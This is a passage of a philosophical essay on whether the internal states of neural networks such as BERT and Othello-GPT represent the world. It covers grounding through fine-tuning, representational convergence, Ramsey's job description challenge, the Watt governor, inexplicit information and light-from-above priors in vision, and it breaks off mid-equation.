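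One reply is that representing the world may help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but the frog's state is about flies. So even if the loss measures only word prediction, that doesn't show that a network's states are only about words.

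This reply is stronger the more closely the training text follows the facts. Othello-GPT learned from lists of legal moves, and the board determined which moves were legal, so a state that tracked the board was bound to help predict them. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière use models of this kind to argue, tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. But ordinary text includes errors, lies and fiction, and a state that tracks what a certain sort of writer would say helps predict all of it, even where the writer is wrong and tracking the truth would not help.

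In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) base their main argument on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by predicting tokens. They argue that fine-tuning can give the model an ultimate function that involves the world. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by norms such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Developers then train a second model to predict these rankings, and adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly.

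Whether an answer about Australia's capital is true depends on a fact about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that an internal state has the function of carrying information about the world if it survives fine-tuning because it helps the model give true answers. On their view, such a state misrepresents when it makes the model say something false. The model needn't be very accurate for its states to represent the world. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator, but their internal states still represent predators.

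The weak point is that people rank answers by what they believe. Goldstein and Levinstein, setting out the sceptic's case, describe chatbot training as teaching a model to "tell people what they want to hear". If the raters share a misconception, fine-tuning favours it. This is the disjunction problem again, with "true" and "true according to the raters" in place of flies and bees. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that truth explains most of the rankings, since people often check the facts and are often right, and that the mistaken rankings are like the bees. That answer is fairly strong for facts that are easy to check, but weak for claims the raters could only guess at.

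Other kinds of training depend less on human judgments about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from combinations of images, language, bodily states and actions. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that succeed. For example, a gripper that closes beside a cup fails to pick it up, regardless of what anyone believes about where the cup is.

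### The world or people's descriptions of it

Fine-tuning addresses only half the worry about text. A state also has to carry information about the thing it represents, and language models have no contact with cats or uranium except through what people write. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, another abstract from the 2026 conference, raises the possibility that the models' states represent only human representations. On this view, a state that seems to be about cats is really about how certain groups of people think or write about cats.

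Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people rely on such chains too. Most people know of enriched uranium only through other people, but their thoughts are still about uranium. On this account, a language model is one more link in the chain of testimony. The comparison has limits, because someone who reads about uranium has seen and handled other metals, while a language model trained only on text depends on other people's reports for everything. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their blog post that this is a substantial difference from the biological case.

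They deny that adding other senses would be enough to remove it. They imagine an implant called a sensorigraph that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. Engineers collect recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of each recording. The network's state for "cat" would be richly linked to how cats look and sound. But the network would still be learning from records of other creatures' interactions with the world, as a language model does.

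*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* sets out three options for a theory of representation in AI. One is to apply the best existing theories, which philosophers developed for animals, unchanged. The paper describes this as unpromising, because most current systems lack direct causal links to the world and none underwent natural selection. It is also unclear whether training counts as the kind of learning that can give states representational functions.

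Another option, roughly the one Coelho Mollo and Millière take, is to adjust those theories to allow indirect links and selection by training. To establish that a system represents the world, defenders of the adjusted theory must show that the indirect links reach past the text to the things it describes, and that training selected states for tracking those things and not just people's descriptions of them. If they fail, explanations of AI systems in terms of representations would differ fundamentally from those in cognitive science.

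The remaining option is to develop a new theory for neural networks. If it also relies on information and selection, it may be the same as the adjusted theory. If it doesn't, researchers have less reason to borrow the methods of cognitive science, which assume representations of the familiar kind. Deployment functions illustrate this choice because they keep the requirement that states carry information but replace selection with human purposes.

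Some states in a network may be about the world and others about the text. Descriptions differ from the facts in common misconceptions, fiction and outdated text. A state that follows the facts in such cases, and improves the model's answers by doing so, is a much better candidate for being about the world than one that follows the wording. This issue hardly arises for grammatical number, because the subject of a sentence is part of the text.

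### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Some researchers take similarities between the internal states of different networks as evidence that the networks represent a common reality. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between models of images and models of text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

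The evidence comes from kernel alignment. For each pair of inputs, researchers measure how similar a network's two activations are, often with the dot product

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

where f(x) is the activation for input x. The full table of these values is the network's kernel. Suppose an image model rates a dog and a wolf as 0.9 similar, a dog and a teacup as 0.2, and a wolf and a teacup as 0.1. A language model, given captions for the same pictures, produces 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The two models are closely aligned, even though their activations may have different lengths and no entries in common. Landau and Keren report Huh and colleagues' finding that alignment of this kind grows as models get bigger and perform better.

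Landau and Keren object that such alignment doesn't determine what a network's states are about. It shows only that two networks organise their inputs in similar ways. If poor lighting makes a horse produce the same state as a dog in both networks, the networks agree, and the alignment score gives no basis for calling this an error.

Similarity alone can't determine what a state is about. In a test of GPT-3's colour concepts that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers rotated a space of colours by 90 degrees. This kept the distances between colours the same but matched each colour word with a different place in the space. A set of states with the right pattern of distances would fit the colours either way, so the distances can't determine which state is about red. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that, in general, structural matches between two sets of things are trivially easy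 to find. They think such a match can contribute to content only alongside causal links and a suitable history.

Landau and Keren accept that networks trained on large datasets may develop similar useful structures, but they don't accept that this similarity shows that the networks are converging on reality itself. That inference resembles a disputed argument about successful scientific theories. To say what the structures represent, researchers would have to identify the relevant vehicles, trace how later processing uses them, and show how they contribute to success and failure at particular tasks.

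Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, question the measurements themselves. Many alignment scores depend on the covariances between the entries of one network's activations and the entries of the other's. With a finite number of inputs, these covariances don't come out at exactly zero even for unrelated networks. If the activations have d₁ and d₂ entries, and all the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected sum of the squared covariances over n inputs is

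d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

With 1,001 inputs, this is 10 for two networks with 100 entries each and 1,000 for two networks with 1,000 entries each. The usual scores divide by a measure of the variation within each network, but that measure grows more slowly, so wider networks still look more alike by chance.

Depth adds a second bias because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give them 144 chances to find a high score, and two 48-layer networks give them 2,304.

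Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They match each input's activation in one network with the activation for a random input in the other, recompute the score, and repeat this many times to see what scores arise by chance. They then count only the amount by which the real score exceeds a high threshold set by the shuffled scores. When they report the best score over all pairs of layers, they also take the best score from each shuffle.

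After this correction, most of the convergence in scores based on the overall shape of the activations disappeared. Image and language models still agreed significantly on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. To measure this agreement, researchers find the k inputs closest to each input in each network and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. With n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), which is 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, however wide the networks are. Gröger and colleagues' revised claim, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods.

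Landau and Keren think this result supports their worry about inferring content from similarity. It does weaken the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, but their objection about content would apply even if every score had survived, because the scores measure how similar networks are to each other, not how they relate to the world.

The surviving agreement may bear on Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that if language models have contents at all, those contents could be partly or wholly alien, and could divide the world along lines that match no human concept. If an image model and a language model put the same items next to each other, at least some of their groupings aren't peculiar to one network or one kind of data. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the shared groupings could come from the world or from human habits of sorting it.

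## Whether representation is in the network or in the description

Theories of content try to say what a representation is about, and they take for granted that there is one. Some philosophers think researchers assume this too quickly. William Ramsey was a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing neural network models of the mind. He recalls in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that asking how the parts of these models functioned as representations often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?"

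### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey's job description challenge is to say what a state must do inside a system to serve as a representation. This differs from saying what gives the state its particular content. A map of Toronto and a map of Paris have different contents but do the same sort of job.

That description must also show how the state's content matters to the way the system uses the state. Otherwise the state may be just a relay, passing an effect from one part of the system to another. When someone presses a doorbell, a current runs through a wire and makes the bell ring. The current is a reliable sign of a visitor, but an electrician can explain all of this without saying that the current represents anyone.

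Ramsey's main complaint is about treating "receptors" as representations. Receptors are states that some condition in the environment reliably activates, and the usual examples include the cells in a frog's visual system that respond to flies. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains the complaint with the immune system, which reacts reliably to infections but doesn't represent them. If a reliable response were enough for representation, the claim that thinking involves representations would mean only that thinking involves states that particular conditions trigger, which Ramsey calls a "remarkably boring thesis".

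BERT's number state looks a lot like a receptor. Probes and edits show that plural subjects produce this state and that it affects the verb, but both could be true of a relay. Harding and Yetman also require the state to affect the output because of the information it carries. The current in a doorbell arguably meets that requirement too, since it rings the bell at the right times only because it correlates with presses of the button.

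Ramsey does accept some internal representations, such as the symbols in classical computer models of the mind. These symbols make up a model or simulation, and each one stands in for part of what the computer is modelling. Othello-GPT is a better candidate for this kind of representation than BERT. Some of its neurons respond to combinations of squares, so the result depends on how its states for individual squares fit together, as it does with a map.

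Several philosophers think Ramsey dismisses receptors too quickly. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* proposes changing the information a sensory state conveys while leaving its causal role alone. To adapt this test to BERT, researchers could shuffle the number states among sentences, so that each state kept its usual effect on the verb but no longer correlated with the subject's number. If half the subjects were plural and the state alone decided the verb, BERT would be right only about half the time, which would show that its success depends on the information. But Ramsey could reply that crossing the wires of two neighbours' doorbells has the same sort of effect.

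In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi defends counting receptors as representations, but only in systems that people construe as organisms. Ward reports Robert Rupert's related view that detectors are genuine representations when they belong to a cognitive system. Both views exclude the doorbell. On either view, we must also decide what sort of system BERT is before we can say whether its number state is a representation.

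Ward is concerned with states that shape what a system does. Some of these are only triggers. A motor neuron's firing tends to make a muscle contract, but it doesn't represent the command "contract". Ward argues that such a state represents an instruction only if it can bring about an outcome without being tied to one behaviour. By this test, a direction close to a network's output would be a trigger if it only ever raised the score for "are". It would have a better claim to be a representation if it produced agreement through "are", "were", "have" or a later "they", depending on the sentence.

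### The Watt governor

For about thirty years, philosophers have tested their views of representation on a much simpler machine, James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when its load changes. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens.

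At a steady speed, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (lΩ²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms 0.4 metres long, the angle is 47° at 6 radians per second (about 57 turns a minute) and 60° at 7 (about 67 turns a minute).

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the arm angle does not represent the speed of the engine, and that minds might work without representations too. Bechtel answered each of van Gelder's arguments in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

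Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Two equations, one for the arms and one for the engine, are enough to explain what it does. Bechtel replied that an explanation can rely on a representation without using the word. The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into something the linkage could use. Someone who doesn't understand the machine needs to learn that the arms register the speed.

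Van Gelder also held that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but thought the angle does represent speed because the valve mechanism uses it as an indicator of speed.

Van Gelder also argued that the correlation between arm angle and spindle speed is poor. The arms take time to move, so the angle matches the speed only when the machine has settled. Suppose the load drops and the spindle quickly speeds up from 6 to 7 radians per second. For a moment the arms are still near 47°, the angle for the old speed, and the valve is open too wide. Bechtel counted this as a brief misrepresentation, which a theory of representation ought to allow.

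Van Gelder relied mainly on the fact that angle and speed continuously determine each other. He thought this relationship was "much more subtle and complex" than the standard concept of representation could handle. Bechtel saw no reason why a state couldn't stand in for something it also helps to change.

Bechtel seems right about the last two points, judging by a car's speedometer. Its needle lags behind the car's speed, and the driver changes that speed in response to the needle, yet the needle plainly represents the speed. But a driver reads the speedometer, while only a linkage responds to the governor's arms, which raises Ramsey's challenge again, here as the question of whether a linkage can fill the driver's role.

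Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, went further and argued that every control system needs representations, since it can't regulate something without information about it. Unlike teleosemantics, this account doesn't make representation depend on the system's history, so a governor that came together by accident would represent engine speed just as Watt's did.

### What the governor implies for a network direction

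If Bechtel's 1998 account is right, BERT's number state is a representation because it carries information about the subject and later layers use it. The arm angle is a representation for the same reason, so calling the number state a representation attributes nothing to BERT that a steam engine lacks. Bechtel calls such representations "very low-level" and distinguishes them from the concepts people use in reasoning and planning. The 2011 account is harder to apply because a controller has to regulate something, and it isn't clear what BERT regulates when it fills in a missing word.

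Even if van Gelder is right about the governor, BERT's number state may still represent something. BERT computes its layers in order, and its number state has no effect on the subject that produced it, so the argument from mutual influence doesn't apply. The argument about lag doesn't apply either. The argument about explanation does, because BERT's weights and input already determine its output. But two equations are enough to describe the governor, whereas base BERT has about 110 million weights. No one can understand BERT's choice of verb by following all that arithmetic, so describing a direction in terms of grammatical number helps much more than describing the arm angle in terms of speed.

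### Content as a real property or a gloss

Robust realists hold that some internal states have content however anyone describes them. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* sets out their case. They argue that representations have causes and effects, and that scientists have observed and manipulated them. They also think it would be surprising if theories that mention representations didn't accurately describe the structure of the brain.

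A realist needs evidence that a network direction meets the conditions in the right definition of representation before accepting that it has content. Realists disagree about those conditions. Successful edits to the direction would be strong evidence for a realist who thinks it only has to carry information that the network uses, but Ramsey would want evidence that it works as part of an internal model of some domain.

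Richmond objects that the realists' arguments show less than realists think. People can stub their toes on trees, even though biologists doubt that any one thing makes something a tree. Similarly, manipulating a state shows that it exists and has effects, not that it has a special property of being a representation. Hao and Linzen's edits show that BERT has a state that affects its verbs, but realists and their critics disagree about whether that state also has this property.

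As Richmond describes the philosopher Frances Egan's view, a scientific theory proper characterises a system without mentioning representation, often in mathematical terms. Content is a "gloss" outside the theory that helps people communicate and connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain. In the earlier made-up network, the theory would include the formula for the margin in favour of "are". Saying that an activation represents a plural subject would explain how that formula relates to grammar.

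On Egan's view, researchers therefore need evidence that the network performs the computation, which interventions can supply, and a gloss that makes sense of the network's success at some task. They don't also have to test whether the content is really in the network.

Critics, including Karen Neander, argue that Egan's view is unstable. If a state needs very little to count as a representation, her view is hard to tell apart from the view that there are no representations. If it needs more, realists can add the extra requirements to their own definition. The objection is strongest against the claim that a state can literally be a representation because of how scientists talk about it, and weaker against the advice to keep the computation separate from the description.

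### What talk of representation lets researchers do

Richmond proposes asking what the notion of representation lets scientists do, instead of looking for a definition. Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. By treating its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations, they can form hypotheses about how the parts interact. Researchers did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon, when they modelled its gears in terms of those movements. In each case, talk of representation lets people use a structure from outside the system as a model of the causes inside it.

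Richmond would accept as evidence the success of the resulting models, which should be accurate and should predict and generalise better than the alternatives. Singh and colleagues' account of Othello-GPT has some of these virtues, since describing neurons in terms of squares and discs let them predict the effects of switching those neurons off. Richmond regards the Watt governor as a very weak case, because people generally understand how it works without referring to its environment, except to describe its inputs and outputs.

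Richmond warns against turning this account into a definition. One person's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, is an excellent model of another's. If being well modelled by something were enough to represent it, everyone's hippocampus would represent everyone else's. The account is therefore a good defence of interpretability researchers labelling a direction "plural", but it doesn't support further conclusions that depend on the direction having content in its own right.

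### Doubts about deep networks

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that networks trivially contain representations in the sense common in neuroscience, where internal patterns count because of what they do. Duede questions whether networks also represent in the way a scientific model represents its target. In a simple statistical model that predicts weight from height, the main number in the formula corresponds to how much heavier people tend to be for each extra centimetre. At the other extreme, physicists have modelled flowing liquids with a flat grid updated by rules in discrete steps. The model represents the overall flow, but many details of the grid correspond to nothing in the liquid.

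Duede argues that deep networks are more like the grid. Their inputs and outputs stand for aspects of the world, but there is no good general reason to believe that the units and weights in between do too. Networks are too opaque for researchers to settle the matter by inspection, and Duede doesn't claim to have shown that the units and weights don't stand for anything in the world.

Interpreting a large proportion of a network's units and weights would establish that the whole network mirrors its subject matter. Singh and colleagues made some progress towards this by finding rules for nearly half the neurons in one layer of Othello-GPT. But Othello-GPT is a small network trained on a board game, and a single state for grammatical number in BERT falls much further short of Duede's standard. This is a reason for caution about claims regarding whole networks, but not a reason to deny that one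 state in BERT represents grammatical number.

### Three standards for one word

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "representation" differently. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists (Richmond among them), distinguishes three standards.

The loosest standard, common in machine learning, requires only that a state carry information. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A stricter standard requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. Neuroscientists often test the format with linear decoders. For example, the signals leaving the eye already contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder can extract it only after several more stages of processing. The strictest standard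 requires that the system actually use the state. Many philosophers and some neuroscientists hold this view, and interpretability researchers increasingly test for such use with interventions.

A researcher may also use one standard for representation when thinking and another when publishing. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to place stickers on a chart showing which standard they used for each. Some said they used a looser standard when publishing, and nobody said the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers may mean less by "represents" in a paper than they do in their own thinking.

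A dispute is merely verbal if the two sides would agree once they said which standard they meant. Suppose a computer scientist says that an untrained copy of Othello-GPT represents the board, because a probe reads the squares better than chance. A philosopher denies it, because the copy doesn't use that information to find legal moves. Both can accept all the same results, so they disagree only about the word "represents". But if two researchers disagree about whether a network's later layers use a certain direction, intervening on that direction could show that one of them is wrong.

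The dispute over the governor is harder to resolve. Its arm angle meets all three standards, and van Gelder and Bechtel agree about how the machine works. They also roughly agree that a representation stands in for something else. They disagree about whether describing the angle as a stand-in explains anything that the equations leave out, and further measurements of the engine would not settle that.

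Baker and colleagues think that for most scientific purposes it matters little which states are "really" representations. They compare the exceptions to decisions about punishment, where it matters whether someone is really responsible, and about animal welfare, where it matters whether an animal is really in pain. They also accept that a system could meet all three standards without having a mind, understanding or beliefs.

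## Presupposition: what a system takes for granted without representing it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because the rival program's opponents could usually expect to chase its queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

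Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked what could make the designer's description true. One possibility is that the program, CHESS, has a rule for bringing out whichever piece it currently rates highest. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so CHESS would form the goal of bringing out the queen as it ran, even though its programmer never wrote that goal. Cummins finds this case boring and instead supposes that CHESS never represents this goal. CHESS may still have the information that the queen should come out early, in a sense that helps explain how it plays. Cummins calls this inexplicit information, meaning information, possibly false, that a system has although none of its states has that content.

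### Information without a representation

Some inexplicit information lies in the order of a program's steps. Cummins imagines a program that looks for faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitor check, the system has the information that the power supply is working, because otherwise it would not have got that far. Nothing in its memory needs to record this. CHESS could bring its queen out early for a similar reason. Suppose it considers its least valuable pieces first, moves on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move, and scores aggressive moves higher. Few moves are aggressive at the start of a game, so CHESS gets to the queen much too soon.

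Other information depends on the surroundings. The directions "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" can take someone to Cummins's house without stating where it is. Nobody could work out the location without following them, on the ground or on a detailed map. But someone who followed them and ended up at the bus depot could fairly complain that the information was wrong. In chess, the opponents are part of the surroundings, as the streets are for the directions. CHESS might have weak tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Its early queen moves would then result from tactics unrelated to the queen, combined with opponents who want to draw it out.

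Cummins would not attribute the belief to CHESS even if its program contained the instruction "If it is early in the game, then deploy the queen", because executing a rule is different from representing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it doesn't represent the rule "if pulled, then stretch". CHESS likewise executes its instruction without representing that the queen should come out early. The instruction may be stored in a file, but that file is read by the software that runs CHESS, not by CHESS itself. Similarly, the computer reads a neural network's weights to run the network, but the network doesn't read them.

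CHESS represents some things, such as the positions of the pieces. It can use these representations as premises in its reasoning and, if it can learn, can also assess them against evidence. Cummins holds that a representation must meet both conditions to count as a belief. Nothing in CHESS with the content that the queen should come out early meets either condition, so Cummins concludes that CHESS doesn't believe this, although the programmer who wrote the instruction did.

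One reply is that CHESS has procedural knowledge, or know-how. Cummins accepts that such knowledge exists but thinks it requires more than executing a rule. A novice who believes that unplugged appliances won't start has to infer that the plug needs checking. An expert may remember the rule "If it doesn't start, check the plug". The expert knows something different from the novice, and will be faster and make different mistakes. But the expert's rule is stored in memory, whereas a system can't reason with or criticize a rule it merely executes, any more than the rubber band can.

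### Presuppositions of mechanisms and of speakers

A mechanism presupposes p if p must be true for the mechanism to succeed reliably at its task, whether or not anything in the mechanism represents p. The directions to Cummins's house presuppose that the blue car is in its usual place. The instruction about the queen presupposes that bringing the queen out early is good strategy, because the instruction helps CHESS win only if that is true. If CHESS contains this instruction, the designer noticed a false presupposition rather than a false belief.

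Presuppositions of this kind are very common. The same directions presuppose that nobody has closed the road, that the house hasn't burned down and that the traveller can tell left from right. Finding that a mechanism presupposes something therefore reveals a condition on its success, but not how sophisticated the mechanism is. (Philip Kitcher's "presuppositional posits", which belong to the debate about scientific theories, are something else.)

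The philosopher Robert Stalnaker uses "presupposition" for an attitude of speakers. Speakers presuppose whatever they treat as common ground, which is what the participants in a conversation all take for granted and suppose that the others take for granted too. For example, someone who says "My brother is picking me up" normally presupposes that they have a brother.

For Stalnaker, presupposition is an attitude of a speaker, who can presuppose something without believing it by accepting it for the purposes of the conversation. A guide on a ghost tour may tell visitors which room the ghost prefers, and the tour can go well even though there is no ghost. A mechanism presupposes p in the different sense that its success depends on p. It therefore tends to fail if p is false, and p may be something nobody has ever thought of. So an argument that a network presupposes p in this sense gives no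 reason to think that it has the attitude Stalnaker describes.

### Light from above

In a well-studied case from human vision, researchers disagree about whether anything in the visual system represents the direction of light that the system presupposes. A flat disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, but it looks like a dent when the page is turned upside down. The original picture could equally show a dent lit from below, so the image alone doesn't settle the shape. The visual system works as though light comes from above, and it presupposes something close to this, because it would often get shapes wrong in a world where light came from below.

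Many vision scientists describe the assumption as a prior in a calculation that follows Bayes' rule, which Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, write as

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D)

Here D is the image and H is a hypothesis about the scene, for example that the disc is a bump. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the image arrives, and P(D | H) is the likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis fits the image. The less informative the image, the more the prior affects the result.

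Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, fitted a model of this kind to people's judgements of shaded discs. Suppose the brightest edge of a disc is at angle θ from the top. If the disc is a bump, the light comes from θ, and if it is a dent, the light comes from the opposite side. The model's prior for the direction of the light is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle, with its peak at μ and a concentration of κ. If bumps and dents are equally common, the rule gives

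P(bump | image) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2κ cos(θ − μ)))

With κ = 1 and the assumed light directly overhead (μ = 0°), the probability of a bump is 88% for a disc whose brightest edge is at the top and 59% for one whose brightest edge is 80° to the right. If the assumed light moves 30° to the left, the second probability drops to 34%. Adams and colleagues assumed that how often people report each shape matches its probability, and on average their model accounted for about 92% of the variation in responses.

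### The case for wiring

Orlandi (2011), in *Embedded seeing-as*, compares the visual system to an optical fire alarm, in which smoke scatters a beam of light onto a sensor and sets off the alarm. The alarm relies on the fact that smoke scatters light and usually comes from fire, but it doesn't represent this. On this view, the visual system similarly relies on the fact that light usually comes from above, without representing it. That fact explains why evolution and experience wired the system as they did, and the wiring explains what people see. Orlandi argues that a theory without represented assumptions is simpler and explains just as much.

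In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi accepts that Bayesian models can predict what people see, but denies that this shows the visual system represents a prior. Researchers have also built Bayesian models of cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits, and Orlandi thinks those cells only act as if they were testing hypotheses. Orlandi calls priors "biases", features that make a system more likely to go from one state to another but aren't about anything. A bias could be a connection between groups of neurons in a brain, or the strength of the connections between units in an artificial network.

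Orlandi gives several reasons for this description. A premise combines with other premises to support a conclusion, while a prior seems to work more like a valve, making one hypothesis more probable and another less. Priors also seem to be confined to perception, so people are unaware of them and can't use them in other kinds of thinking. (Stephen Stich calls states cut off from general reasoning in this way "subdoxastic".) Finally, perception resists contrary evidence, as when an illusion persists even though the viewer knows it is an illusion.

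The last two reasons correspond closely to Cummins's marks of belief. If Orlandi is right about them, the visual system doesn't believe that light comes from above. But these reasons are weaker evidence against representation, since a state can represent something without being available for general reasoning. BERT's number state is a good candidate for a representation of number even though nobody has shown that BERT can use it as a premise. The comparison with a valve bears more directly on representation, but one commenter in the online discussion of Orlandi's paper replied that a bias whose strength follows Bayes' rule is exactly what Bayesians mean by inference.

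In a review of Orlandi's 2014 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Michael Rescorla objects that explaining where a prior comes from doesn't make the prior unnecessary. The masses of other bodies explain the force on a planet, but the force still explains the planet's acceleration. In the same way, the fact that light usually comes from above could explain the prior, and the prior could explain what people see.

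Orlandi replies that the comparison fails because Bayesian accounts don't explain what they set out to explain. An image is compatible with endlessly many scenes, but the account of the shaded disc starts with only two, a bump and a dent. Orlandi asks why we should suppose that the image can narrow endless possibilities down to two but not to one. The obvious answer is that a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same image, so something about the viewer must favour the bump. Orlandi can agree and say that the viewer's wiring favours it.

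### Changing the assumption by experience

Rescorla's stronger argument is that experience can change the prior, and it relies on a 2004 experiment by Adams, Graf and Ernst. As Colombo (2017) explains in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, adults first judged by sight whether shaded shapes were bumps or dents. During training they could also touch the shapes, and what they felt was consistent with light from further to one side. When they went back to judging by sight, the light direction they assumed had shifted significantly towards that side.

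In a conference abstract from the same year, *Re-learning the light source prior* (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004), the team reported training people with light 30° to one side or the other of the direction each person had originally assumed. The new assumption also affected how people judged the lightness or darkness of a surface, a task they hadn't trained on.

In 2010, Adams and colleagues tested what drives the change. They measured each person's assumption with eight judgements at each of 24 orientations, then shifted the training light by 30°. One group of 11 people saw the discs with one eye and then touched them. A second group of 11 did the same but also saw the discs with both eyes while touching them, which made the shapes clear from the start. The first group's assumption changed significantly on the first day, while the second group's didn't. Adams and colleagues concluded that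 people learn most efficiently when they first see the wrong shape and then have to correct it, which they call an "oops" factor. Among people who trained for two days, the effects persisted over the following week despite everyday exposure to overhead light.

These results count against the idea that evidence can't change the prior. But Orlandi allows that biases can respond to changes in the environment, and touching a shape that looks like a bump but feels like a dent may be such a change. Rescorla objects that appealing to new wiring doesn't explain why a particular history produces a particular way of seeing, whereas a change in the prior does. Neural network training suggests a partial answer, because the rule for adjusting weights explains how errors produce a particular set of connections, and this explanation doesn't appeal to a represented assumption.

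The transfer between tasks is harder for Orlandi to explain. If the visual system stores the direction of the light in one place and uses it for shape and lightness, one change should affect both judgements. If each task has its own wiring, it is not obvious why training on one would affect the other. But transfer has limits. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, Champion and Adams (2007) found that training changed the assumed direction of light in a shape-judgement task but not in a visual search task, where people look for an odd shape among others.

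People can also learn different assumptions for different settings. In *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, people learned over a few hours that red light came from roughly overhead and green light from a direction 10° away. This could mean that the visual system has a state for the expected direction of light, which changes with the colour. It could also mean that training linked each combination of colour and shading directly to a shape.

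Other findings show a difference between the general assumption that light comes from above and an estimate of where it comes from in a particular scene. Colombo reports an experiment in which barely visible, low-contrast shadows overrode the general assumption. The visual system therefore responds to the lighting in front of it, and a state that tracked the light from scene to scene would be a better candidate for a representation than a fixed default. However, Murray and Adams (2019) write in *Visual perception and natural illumination* that there is no standard model of how the visual system represents lighting, and that in some models it doesn't represent lighting at all for some purposes. They also describe an experiment in which people allowed for large changes in lighting when judging shape but couldn't detect those changes when asked to. So even if the visual system represents the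 lighting, the person may not be able to use that information as a premise.

### An experiment with coloured discs

In *Vision and abstraction*, Mole and Zhao (2015) tried to refute Orlandi's wider claim that vision doesn't use representations to produce what people see. They accepted Orlandi's demanding standard for representation, which requires a state to concern something absent from the senses and to abstract away from changing conditions such as the intensity of light on the retina.

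In the main experiment, 56 students each saw 400 arrays of three to ten coloured discs. For half the students, certain colours always appeared together. A red disc, for instance, always had a blue disc immediately to its right, wherever the pair appeared on the screen. The students showed no awareness of the pattern. After a break of about two minutes, all the students saw a single disc for a tenth of a second, and three seconds later they had to point to where it had been. Students who had seen the fixed pairs placed a red disc slightly further to the right than the other students did, towards where the blue one would have been.

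Mole and Zhao argue that the students' visual systems had stored the pattern. They say this information meets Orlandi's standard because it concerned blue discs that were no longer there and a pattern that stayed the same across screen positions. They acknowledge that memory or the choice of response might explain part of the effect. To show that expectations can affect vision itself, they cite a brain-imaging study of 24 people by Kok and colleagues, in which the pitch of a tone predicted which way dots would move. The tone affected both the direction people reported and activity in early visual areas.

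The experiment shows that people can pick up an abstract pattern without noticing it, but it doesn't clearly show that they represent the pattern. Orlandi could say that training left the students with a bias to place red discs further to the right. Any lasting effect of past experience involves things that are now absent, so if involving absent things were enough to meet the standard, every learned habit would come close to being a representation. Mole and Zhao call their conclusion provisional.

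### Shared weights and editable states

In an artificial network, researchers can inspect the wiring directly. Convolutional networks, which people often use to classify images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Suppose a tiny one processes a row of eight brightness values x₁ to x₈ by computing

yᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ

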